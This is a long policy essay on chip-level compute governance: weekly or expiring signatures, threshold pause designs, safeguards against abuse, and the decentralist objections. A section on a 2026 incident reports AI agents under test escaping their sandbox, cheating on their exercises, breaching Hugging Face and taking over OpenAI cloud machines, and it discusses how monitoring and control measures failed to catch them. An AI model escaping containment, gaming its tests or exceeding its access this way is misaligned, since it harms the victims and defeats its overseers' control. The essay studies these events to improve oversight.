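Countries could require developers to provide evidence of how they trained a model before selling it there, wherever the data centre was. This would not affect developers who never sold their models. European ports use a similar approach with ships, whose owners can register them in countries with lax rules. Since 1982 the ports have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships, and they can detain unsafe ones wherever they are registered.

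Shopping around between regulators also protects people from abuse, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) concluded in *Fragmentation and the Future* that it can be beneficial. A customer whose regulator favours a local rival can move its work to another country, so a regulator that wants to keep data centres has a reason not to abuse its power. But this protection disappears if the same key controls the chips in every data centre.

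Overlapping authorities also create more paperwork and raise the risk of leaks. If five authorities each require a quarterly report in their own format, a company writes 20 reports a year. A common form would reduce this to four, but all five authorities would still hold copies. If each had a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%. Requiring several governments to agree before stopping a user can reduce abuse, but sharing the data among them only increases the risk of a leak.

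From 1954, newly incorporated cities in Los Angeles County could avoid some duplication by choosing the services they wanted and buying them from the county, another city or a private firm. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty. Small countries could likewise buy chip inspections from a shared laboratory and still decide for themselves how to act on the results. Sharing suits testing because testing needs rare equipment, and crime laboratories also worked better when there were few of them. The countries would need at least two laboratories to choose from, or they would create another single vendor.

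Finally, authorities that share a decision can blame one another for it. Suppose A and C vote to stop the drug company's chips for a month, and the suspicion turns out to be false. C can say it only supplied intelligence, A can say it relied on C, and B can say it was outvoted. A treaty could require the government that requested the stop to give signed reasons, and to pay compensation if a tribunal found them inadequate. It could also require the others to state whether they had examined the evidence or merely accepted it. But the risk of having to pay might discourage a government from reporting a well-founded suspicion that it could not yet prove.

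## Acting fast in an emergency

Governments that share the power to stop a chip need time to agree, and they may not have much in an emergency. Most safeguards against abuse also slow down honest operators. How much this matters depends on which part of the response a safeguard delays and how long that part would take without the safeguard.

### Where the time goes

Someone has to notice the danger, people with authority have to decide on a halt, key holders have to sign an order or refuse to renew a licence, and the chips have to stop.

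| Part of the response | Safeguards that lengthen it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Proofs that reveal only a yes or no, early deletion of records, records that stay with separate providers |
| Decision | Votes among several governments, a judge's approval, a duty to give reasons |
| Signature | High thresholds, keys in vaults, public logs and witnesses |
| Effect on the chips | Licences that run out in place of orders to stop, waiting periods before new rules apply |

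Suppose detection takes six days, the decision takes one day, the signatures take two hours and the chips stop within a minute. Collecting the signatures in two seconds would shorten the whole response by only about 1%.

Software can combine signatures within seconds, but collecting them from people takes longer. A key holder who carries a signing device can respond in minutes, while one who has to travel to a vault may need a day. Vaults protect keys from theft, so an operator might keep the keys that authorize a short pause within reach and lock away the keys that can change the rules.

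### Waiting for permission to run out

Under Buterin's proposal for weekly signatures, the signers stop the chips by withholding the next signature. The chips keep running until the current one expires, which takes up to seven days if the danger appears just after a new signature has gone out, and three and a half days on average if it appears at a random moment. Signers would probably publish each signature early so that a brief outage did not stop the world's industrial AI hardware. If they published it two days before the old one expired, the longest wait would be nine days.

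With FlexHEG's example lifetime of three months, the delay is about 90 days at worst and 45 on average. A frontier training run can take three months, so a developer could start and finish one after the approvers had agreed to forbid it. Aarne and Petrie expect that approvers may have to shorten the lifetimes if AI starts to develop very fast. The approvers would have to do this before an emergency, because each update carries its own lifetime and a chip gets the shorter one only when it installs the next update.

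Hourly licences would reduce the worst case to an hour. But the signers would have to renew them 8,760 times a year instead of 52, so they would need software to sign automatically. Any outage of the signing service longer than an hour would also stop every chip.

A signed order to stop can reach a connected chip within seconds. Ma and Forzani expect that a chip would spend most of its reaction time checking the signature. But an owner can block the order by disconnecting the chip. A stop order is also easier to abuse than a licence, because an operator can send it at any moment, and a thief who steals enough keys can shut down other people's computing. A system could use stop orders for connected chips and expiring licences to stop disconnected ones within a week.

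How fast a halt needs to be depends on what a cheat could achieve before the halt takes effect. Aarne and Petrie considered whether a state could break an agreement and gain a decisive advantage before others reacted. If the others could check compliance almost continuously, the state might have only hours, and in 2025 they did not find it plausible that this would be enough. They also point out that building restrictions into chips can slow the reaction, because the other states would have to find a way to remove them before responding. Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, those states can drop their own restrictions as soon as they catch a cheat.

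### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents computer-security exercises in an environment that was meant to have no internet access, and they looked for the answers outside it. The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | Event |
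|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects suspicious network activity. Staff trace it to a security test and advise that they need not stop the test. |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of an internal software server, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Security tests resume after repairs. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server. |
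| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal credentials to the agents. |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| 13 July | Agents copy Hugging Face's private source code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to the tests. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests. |
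| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the main model. |

The shutdown began about eight and a half days after the first disclosure of credentials. For 97% of that time, OpenAI had no alert that led it to act. In the remaining five and a half hours, agents still read 956 stored secrets and took over a machine in OpenAI's own cloud. OpenAI needed another ten days to find and shut down every version of the model, although it controlled all the chips involved.

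The agents worked much faster than the people. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several clusters. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on the exercises within four hours.

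Faster signatures would not have helped, because OpenAI could end its own tests without anyone's permission. It had evidence of a serious break-in on 5 July, six days before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it repaired the server and resumed the tests. Even if outside signers had decided that day to withhold their weekly signature, the chips could have kept running until 12 July, the day after the agents got in. An immediate stop order on 5 July would have prevented the attack, but somebody would have had to recognise the need for it.

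OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Its staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. An outside overseer who saw only a count of operations would probably have noticed nothing, because the count does not show what agents are doing. Giving the overseer the models' reasoning would speed up detection but expose the developer's secrets. A law could instead require developers to do this monitoring themselves and report serious alerts immediately.

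OpenAI and Hugging Face each held evidence that would have connected their investigations. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, to ask whether OpenAI was also affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it already had. The name of OpenAI's server had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

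Comparing this evidence on 16 July would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have prevented some of the damage at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents used key material that earlier agents had left behind. An overseer could run a channel for companies to compare such evidence quickly without handing over their full logs.

A general halt could also have hurt the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked the attack commands because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, on its own servers. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days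 after detecting it. If a worldwide pause had stopped those servers, the analysis would have taken much longer.

### Easy to pause, hard to prolong

A system can require fewer signatures for a short pause than for anything that lasts. Suppose each of five key holders has a 50% chance of answering within an hour, day or night, and a 10% chance of being corrupt, as in the earlier example.

| Signatures needed to pause | Chance that enough holders answer within an hour | Chance that enough holders are corrupt to pause wrongly |
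|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 41% |
| 2 | 81% | 8% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.001% |

Requiring two signatures gives a good chance of a quick pause, but the 8% risk of abuse is acceptable only if a wrongful pause does limited harm, which depends on how the pause can end. If restarting the chips takes four signatures, the two holders who called the pause can keep it going indefinitely, because the other three cannot reach four. If restarting takes three, the others can overrule them. In general, the holders who did not call a pause can end it if the pause and restart thresholds add up to no more than the total number of holders. But a restart threshold of three also lets three reckless holders cancel a justified pause.

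Automatic expiry gives better protection. Two holders could stop the chips for 72 hours, after which the chips would restart unless four holders had signed an extension. This works with a stop order that has an end date, but not with a withheld licence, because a chip without a licence stays off until somebody signs a new one. Adding new rules should take at least as many signatures as an extension, since rules can outlast the emergency.

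Blockchains, digital ledgers that many computers maintain together, face similar emergencies when hackers find a flaw. In October 2022 an attacker created about $570 million in tokens on BNB Chain. Its developers had no emergency switch and had to contact the operators of its computers one by one. By the time they stopped the chain, the attacker had moved roughly $100 million elsewhere.

Some networks have since given emergency keys to a security council. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, lets its 12-member council change the software immediately in an emergency if nine members agree, but they must publish an explanation afterwards. The ordinary procedure includes a vote by token holders and a series of waiting periods, and usually takes more than a month.

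ZKsync, another network built on Ethereum, went further in 2024 by requiring more approvals for longer pauses. Three of 12 council members could freeze the network for 12 hours, and nine could freeze it for seven days. The council could not repeat the 12-hour freeze until after a network upgrade. Replacing the software immediately required approval from nine council members, five of the eight members of a separate guardian group, and the foundation behind the network. These councils mostly protect money, and users can see every action they take. A chip council would need a public log so that chip owners could do the same.

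American surveillance law also allows officials to act first and justify themselves later. The attorney general can approve an emergency intelligence wiretap without a court order but must notify a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the wiretap has to stop and the government generally cannot use what it collected. Congress set this limit at 24 hours in 1978 and extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

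Between 2003 and 2006, the FBI got around such limits to obtain phone records. It sent phone companies more than 700 letters in which it claimed an emergency and promised a subpoena later. The Justice Department's inspector general found that some of the emergencies did not exist and that in many cases nobody had requested a subpoena. The phone companies relied on the FBI's word. A chip could not verify that an emergency was real either, but it could reject an order that had no end date or did not appear in the public log.

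A tribunal should review each pause, including those that end on their own. Since a wrongful pause cannot be undone, the tribunal could order compensation for the owners. Signers might hesitate in a real emergency if they had to pay for honest mistakes, so the money should come from a common fund. A signer who knowingly gave false reasons could lose the key.

Slowing the chips is a milder first step than stopping them. If compute were the only constraint, the agents at Hugging Face would have needed up to 65 hours at a fifth of their normal speed to do what took them 13. The real delay would be shorter, because agents also wait for other companies' servers. Ma and Forzani add that a throttled AI system could keep up its speed by switching to a weaker model, which would also reduce the danger. The operator could let two holders slow the chips and require three to stop them.

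### False alarms and convenient emergencies

If a real emergency came once in ten years and the alarm system produced one false alarm a month, the signers would face 120 false alarms for each real one. Stopping a million chips for a day each time would cost $48 million a month at $2 per chip-hour, not counting harm to the people who depended on the computing. If they learned to ignore the alarms, they might dismiss the real one, much as OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

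OpenAI's new rule, to pause unless staff can clear the alert, makes sense for a company that can stop one experiment with little loss. A worldwide halt should probably require staff to confirm the threat first. Operators could reduce the conflict between acting fast and waiting for evidence by pausing the suspicious cluster first and widening the pause only as evidence accumulated, but this requires chips that can receive individual orders.

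A short limit also does little if officials can declare one emergency after another. After the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, France declared a state of emergency that its parliament extended six times, until November 2017. Within weeks of the attacks, the authorities used the emergency powers to put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest before a UN conference. When the emergency ended, a new law made versions of several of these powers permanent.

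Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which takes a simple majority the first time and 60% after that. Chips could enforce a similar rule for pauses. A first extension might need three of five signatures, a second four, and a third all five. The chips could also cap the number of paused days in a year, but that cap could leave people unprotected in a longer emergency.

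Even a pause that stops every chip hurts some companies and states more than others. A company that has just finished training its model can easily wait three months, while a rival halfway through a run may lose its chance to catch up. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the controls would gain the most, and could call a pause or stage an incident to provoke one.

A government could also abuse a short pause by calling it in the last three days of an election campaign, when opposition parties needed AI tools to answer its claims and voters were using chatbots to follow the news. The tribunal might condemn the pause, but only after the vote. A law could exempt chips that run finished models, or require every signature for a pause close to an election. With the exemption, a pause would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which came from models already capable enough to do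 the damage. Requiring every signature would give an attacker a week in which a pause was harder to call.

### Preparing a pause or halting construction

In December 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres, to slow AI down and bring it under democratic control. Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* reports that Buterin argued governments and engineers should instead prepare a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99% if the risks became more acute. Buterin also wanted policy to distinguish huge data centres from smaller or decentralised systems.

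Buterin writes in *d/acc* that he would save the pause for a critical moment, because he thinks a year of urgent work during a pause could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. A halt therefore does the most good once people are convinced of the danger. He also thinks delaying technology has downsides, because growth has been very good for humanity overall.

He also suggests that cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether a runaway AI wins a "fast-paced battle" against humans. But with his weekly signatures, the signers' refusal could take a week to stop the chips, and the agents at Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours. Weekly signatures are more useful for a danger that builds up over months and needs a year or two of preparation.

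Those who want to act sooner can cite the time it takes to build the button. *d/acc* describes AI safety critics' view that human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that. Suppose every new industrial chip contained the pause component and the world's AI computing power doubled each year. Older chips would make up an eighth of the total after three years, so a 90% cut would become possible only in the fourth year and a 99% cut in the seventh. A building moratorium needs no new hardware and gives nobody control over other people's chips. However, it leaves existing chips running, including any that a dangerous system already uses.

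The strongest alternative for a sudden crisis is a single authority that can order an immediate halt. After the July attack, OpenAI decided to centralise its response and settle in advance who may pause what. A national agency with the same power would not have to wait for other governments to vote. But most of the delay in July came before anyone made the decision, so the agency would have needed to watch the tests closely to do much better. Its operators would then have the most intrusive information and the power to act on it alone.

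A compromise would let one agency stop chips in its own country for 72 hours and require independent signatures for anything longer. Chip signatures would add little at home, where a government can already cut off a data centre's electricity. They would be most useful abroad, where it has to rely on other governments to act in time.

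## Do these designs answer the decentralist case or move the trust elsewhere?

The owner of a chip that obeys signed orders has to rely on somebody, such as an agency, a group of key holders or the factory that built in the signature check. Decentralists doubt that any arrangement of keys and auditors makes this reliance safe. Few of them state the whole argument in one place, but it has four steps:

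1. Oversight gives a few people the power to watch or stop everyone else's computing. Gomes cites Vipra, who warned in 2024 that effective hardware controls would let governments monitor and shut down any computing they found inconvenient.
2. Such powers outgrow their purpose. Vipra considers this likely because surveillance technologies tend to spread to new uses.
3. States can compel the people who run the safeguards. In The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*, Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund, calls the companies that develop AI "highly susceptible to government pressure".
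4. Spreading computing power is therefore safer than guarding control of it. Illia Polosukhin, a co-founder of the blockchain project NEAR, wants AI to run on a network of machines that anyone can join and no authority can switch off.

The conclusion does not follow from the first three steps alone. Unreliable guards can still be better than none, so the argument also needs the claim that widely spread computing power would do less harm.

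### The power to watch or stop

Aarne and Petrie accept that a worldwide regime for controlling compute would have significant potential for abuse. They argue that an agreement under which chips only verify claims gives governments no new way to restrict anyone. This answers the fear that governments will stop people's computing, but only partly answers the fear that they will monitor it, because an official who can demand proofs learns things he could not learn before. Licences for individual chips let the operator cut off a chosen user, which is the power decentralists fear. Buterin's weekly signature lets the signers stop everyone's computing but not single anyone out.

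Most users of large-scale computing already depend on the companies that own it, though decentralists sometimes write as though oversight would end their independence. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. She was responding to Meta's chief executive, who wants to distribute superintelligence widely but does not mention who owns the data centres. A company that rents chips can already lose its account. Oversight adds another party that can cut it off, though a regulator could also require the cloud provider to give reasons for closing an account.

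### Neighbouring plans

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, includes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China register AI chips, inspect data centres and eventually gain the ability to halt each other's chips. In an online comment on the critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, Thane generalised the worry about expanding powers. He argued that for every plan that controls AI without concentrating power, there is a nearly identical plan in which the people carrying it out also take the power. For example, Plan A would have consumer AI services keep no record of users' conversations, but the two governments could drop that promise and adopt everything else.

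One test of a safeguard is how hard it would be to change it into a similar design that allows abuse. To change a limit built into fixed circuits, the operator needs a new generation of chips. To change one in updatable firmware, the operator needs enough signatures. To get around a rule about deleting records, an official may only need to stop following it. The hardware designs do well on this test for changes made after the chips are sold.

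These designs do not constrain the people who write the mandate, who can order an abusive version from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 defence of Plan A, concedes a version of this problem. The plan would ban the training of new open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, but would require companies to publish their research so that others could build equally good models. A less idealistic government could pass the ban without the publishing requirement.

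The same essay argues that people exaggerate the danger. It compares the chip rules to American rules on drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections, and which nobody calls dystopian. It adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to obtain identity checks on their customers and their customers' customers, with little protest.

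The comparison with drugs also supports the other side. Oregon keeps a register of prescriptions and allowed police to read it only with a court order based on probable cause. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration demanded records without one, and in 2017 an appeals court held that federal law overrode the state's requirement. This is far from a police state, but investigators gained access on easier terms than the state legislature had set.

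### People the state can compel

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could easily stop an AI system without any mechanism in the chips. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a directive received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied by switching both models off for everyone. The directive gave no details of the security concern, and the company said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, customers got Fable back on 1 July, after 19 days.

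This supports the claim that a state can compel anyone within its reach. A threshold signature with key holders in several countries is a reasonable answer, since no one government can order enough of them to sign. But it protects only against orders carried out through the chip. If stopping any chip that ran Fable had required signatures from five countries, the chips would have kept running that evening, but Fable would still have been unavailable.

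Anthropic still wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Brukhman concluded instead that access to AI now depends on "the whim of the government".

### Three things that can happen to trust

Critics say that safeguards only move trust somewhere else, which could mean any of three things.

These designs may move trust to a new party. When a sealed device counts a developer's operations, the developer no longer has to trust the regulator with its records, but it has to trust the device's maker. This helps the developer only if the maker has less reason than the regulator to abuse its position or is harder to compel. If the maker and the regulator are in the same country, one government may be able to give orders to both.

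A design can also split trust among parties with opposed interests. The user then has to trust only that they will not all agree to harm him, not that any of them is honest. Suppose an order against a user needs signatures from both the United States and China, and the United States would sign an unjust order 10% of the time. If China would also sign 2% of those orders, the user's risk falls from 10% to 0.2%. If the two governments want the same thing, China would sign all of them and the risk stays at 10%.

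Rivals may well share an interest in restricting a third party. Under Plan A, Washington and Beijing would agree to end the training of new open-weight models, and people who counted on the rivalry to preserve their access to such models would lose it. Thane warns that those who hold power can bargain among themselves to exclude everyone else. Opposed interests therefore protect the rivals from each other much better than they protect the public. Gomes suggests giving civil society groups formal seats in the oversight system, access to its logs, and the right to challenge decisions before an independent reviewer.

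A split can also create a new danger for the parties. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that under Plan A each power could cripple the other's economy, though it would face retaliation. A country that depended less on AI chips might decide that the retaliation was worth it. Radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, whereas a judgement that AI has become dangerous might come from a panel of experts who disagree. One of the scenario's authors replied that the arrangement would still be much better than having none.

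Finally, public checks may replace trust in a person. A public log lets outsiders see every order, and a chip owner can test a baseline ruleset by running a small job. But checking takes skill and attention. The unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's address sat in public logs for over a year before anyone raised the alarm. Finding a breach also does not undo it. An owner who proves that his chip obeyed an improper order still has a chip that obeys such orders. Someone running a downloaded model on an ordinary computer can ignore the operator. Decentralists want that ability to leave, which checking does not provide.

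The table applies these distinctions to the main safeguards, from the point of view of the chip's user.

| Safeguard | Without it, the user trusts | With it, the user trusts | Sign of a breach | What happens to the trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow function in fixed circuits | The operator, not to use the chip for other ends | The designer and factory, to have built nothing else in | A laboratory finds a circuit that is not in the published design | It moves |
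| One signal for all chips | The signers, not to single anyone out | The signers, not to stop everybody | Some chips keep running while others stop | A check replaces it for favouritism only |
| Divided signing key | One key holder | Enough holders to refuse | Names on a bad order, if holders sign separately; none if the signatures are combined | It splits if the holders answer to different governments |
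| Expiring mandate | The operator, for as long as the law stands | The legislature, to refuse a bad renewal | Lawmakers renew it without a separate debate | It moves |
| Baseline ruleset | The operator, to leave some computing alone | Whoever fixed the baseline in the hardware | A permitted small job fails to run | A check largely replaces it |
| Signed receipts | The overseer, with detailed records | The maker of the counting device | The count disagrees with a power meter; a secret leak may leave no sign | It moves |
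| Zero-knowledge proof about receipts | The overseer, with the exact total | The authors of the proof software and the maker of the device | Researchers find a flaw in the published software | A check replaces part of it, and the rest moves |
| Early deletion of records | The record keeper, not to misuse a large file | The same record keeper, to delete it | Old records turn up in a leak or a court case | It stays, with less at stake |
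| Public log with witnesses | The operator, to admit what it ordered | Enough witnesses to refuse a false log | Two conflicting versions of the log, or a chip that obeys an unlogged order | A check largely replaces it |
| Independent audit | The operator's account of itself | The auditor and whoever can dismiss the auditor | Reports are late, or the post stands empty | It moves |
| Processors from rival blocs | One manufacturer | Two manufacturers, not to collude | The outputs differ and the device locks | It splits |
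| Several authorities | One government | Enough governments to object | A stop goes ahead over a recorded objection | It splits, unless one company's key serves them all |

A user should worry most about the rows where a breach may leave no sign. For example, combined signatures hide who signed, and with early deletion, nobody outside can confirm that a record keeper deleted every copy.

### Whether states would do it anyway

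Aarne and Petrie's broadest defence is that governments will seek control of powerful AI whatever engineers build. The proposal assumes that some AI may prove as dangerous as nuclear technology. Governments are unlikely to adopt anything like the proposal unless they come to believe this, and if they do, they will want some form of oversight anyway. Flexible chips could make that oversight more private, transparent and international. Aarne and Petrie cite US export controls, which already monitor chip sales and may become more intrusive.

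The Fable directive is good evidence that a government without precise tools will use crude ones. It interrupted hundreds of millions of people's access to a product over a concern about foreigners. A mechanism that could limit the order to particular users would have let everyone else keep their access.

The objection is that a ready-made mechanism makes control easier, which Aarne and Petrie concede for some reporting requirements, so governments will use it more often. The Fable order may also have ended sooner because it was so blunt. It hit Americans as well as foreigners, drew a public protest from the company the same day and lasted less than three weeks. An order that quietly stopped a few foreign customers' chips might have lasted much longer.

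Which of the two arguments is stronger depends on the purpose. Suppose a government convinced of a catastrophic danger would act 90% of the time with crude tools. A precise mechanism could raise that to 100% at most. If it also halved the harm to bystanders, the expected harm would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 times the harm of one crude action. For a lesser purpose, such as putting pressure on a country in a trade dispute, the same government might act 2% of the time with crude tools and 20% with precise ones. The expected harm would then be five times as high, even with the harm per action halved. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the reply works well for the catastrophic danger it is meant to address and poorly for the mechanism's other possible uses.

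The case for building the mechanism therefore depends on making it hard to use for minor purposes, either by having it affect all chips together or by requiring many signatures for any selective order. Waiting until the danger is clear would also help. Astral Codex Ten says that nobody expects Plan A to pass soon, and in the scenario it stays politically out of reach until 2028 or 2029. But the chips have to be in data centres before they are of any use, so governments would need to order them while most officials still had only minor purposes in mind.

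Predicting what states will do also doesn't settle whether anyone should help them. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a participant argued that governments would probably restrict open-weight models with or without Plan A. The critic agreed that this was likely but asked why it was a reason to "fold instead of fight".

### What spreading compute would require

The final step of the decentralist argument faces a practical obstacle, because the most capable models still come from large clusters. The strongest evidence that this could change is a project called Templar. Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Templar trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, using hardware from more than 70 independent contributors. On standard benchmarks the model came close to Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.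 Astral Codex Ten estimates that the largest successful run of this kind has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. Such runs would have to double in size ten times to match the 2026 frontier, and the frontier keeps advancing.

Some investors in the field are sceptical too. Jesus Rodriguez, the founder of a crypto data firm, told The Defiant that the gap between decentralised and centralised models has widened. Haseeb Qureshi, of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, expects decentralised networks to have a narrower role, running existing open-weight models cheaply and privately. That would spread the use of AI but not the ability to create it. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* makes a similar criticism of a July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, signed by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, among others. It argues that organisations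 would get models they could modify, but ownership of the infrastructure and the strongest systems would not change.

Even so, private use has some value for people who never try it. The critic of Plan A compares open weights to strong encryption. If enough people use encryption, a government cannot treat it as a sign of guilt, and everyone else can switch to it if threatened. A developer also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, though users depend on the developer for the next one. Most open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could stop giving them away.

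Decentralised computing also depends on trust. Polosukhin's NEAR runs models in trusted execution environments so that customers do not have to trust the strangers whose machines do the work. He says this slows the work by only a few percent, much less than repeating it across a blockchain would. But customers then rely on the chipmaker's keys to verify that the environment is genuine, as overseers do in remote attestation. Both are therefore vulnerable to a government that can compel the chipmaker.

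Such environments can also be attacked by someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from these environments on Intel and AMD machines. A large cloud company can guard its buildings, but in a network that anyone can join, the attacker may own the machine. The network could have three strangers run each job and compare the answers. The customer would then not rely on a single operator for a correct answer, but the work would triple and all three would see the customer's data.

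Someone also has to organise the network. MyToken, a crypto news site, doubts that frontier-scale training can be done without a central coordinator, who would become a point of control. It describes a scheme that sells shares in a model as tokens and leaves open who would choose the data for retraining. If voting power depended on token holdings, a rich investor could buy control of that choice. The advocates quoted here also have a financial interest in these networks. CoinFund invests in such projects, and the token of Bittensor, which The Defiant ranks as the largest of them, rose by as much as 30% within 12 hours of the Fable shutdown.

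If spreading power did succeed, it would arm dangerous people along with everyone else. Qureshi calls cheap, unrestricted frontier AI "a bazooka" and does not want North Korea to have Mythos. Buterin similarly argues in *d/acc* that where attack is easier than defence, spreading power leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking charge as a protector and staying in charge. He thinks decentralisation is safe only alongside better defences, such as secure software and early detection of new diseases. A co-author of Plan A thinks that open weights would probably lead terrorists to engineer pandemics eventually, but that by the early 2030s such defences might be enough to prevent the worst.

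### A narrow pause or no switch at all

Buterin accepts much of the decentralist case. He thinks central authority is often the source of risk, and he wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that the right people are in charge. His preferred rule is legal liability, which gives nobody the power to shut off computers. One version would make the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses in a catastrophe pay for part of the harm, giving them a reason to secure it beforehand.

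He defends the weekly signature, his fallback if liability proves too weak, on the decentralist ground that it would bind everyone equally. He contrasts it with a proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that the United States should win the race to advanced AI and then in effect force China to accept limits.

Other decentralists want no off-switch at all. After the Fable order, Polosukhin called it "a very bad precedent for internet overall" and described blocking a model as an attempt to police thought. Brukhman said that people around the world want AI they can use without permission, "whether the State Department likes that or not". According to Live Bitcoin News' *CoinFund founder warns of AI centralization backs decentralized models*, he warns that without open AI on decentralised networks, AI could fall under censorship and unilateral state control. Both men were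 reacting to a ban on models and did not discuss chips. But if AI must stay beyond the reach of every authority, a pause that exempts nobody is still an off-switch, and it affects more people.

In practice the two camps would disagree most about industrial hardware. Buterin's pause would not affect home computers, so a network built from them would keep working, while one that rented chips in data centres would stop like everyone else. Brukhman's argument about pressure on companies also applies to the three international bodies, since their member states could pressure them. However, an all-or-nothing signal would be poorly suited to censorship.

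Thane's argument applies to this design too. A law that requires a trusted component in every industrial AI chip could be amended slightly to require one that can recognise individual chips. Existing chips would still accept the common signature, so the change would take a new generation of hardware, and anyone who compared the published designs could notice it in advance. Someone who shares Brukhman's view of governments would still expect them to amend the law before the next generation went on sale.
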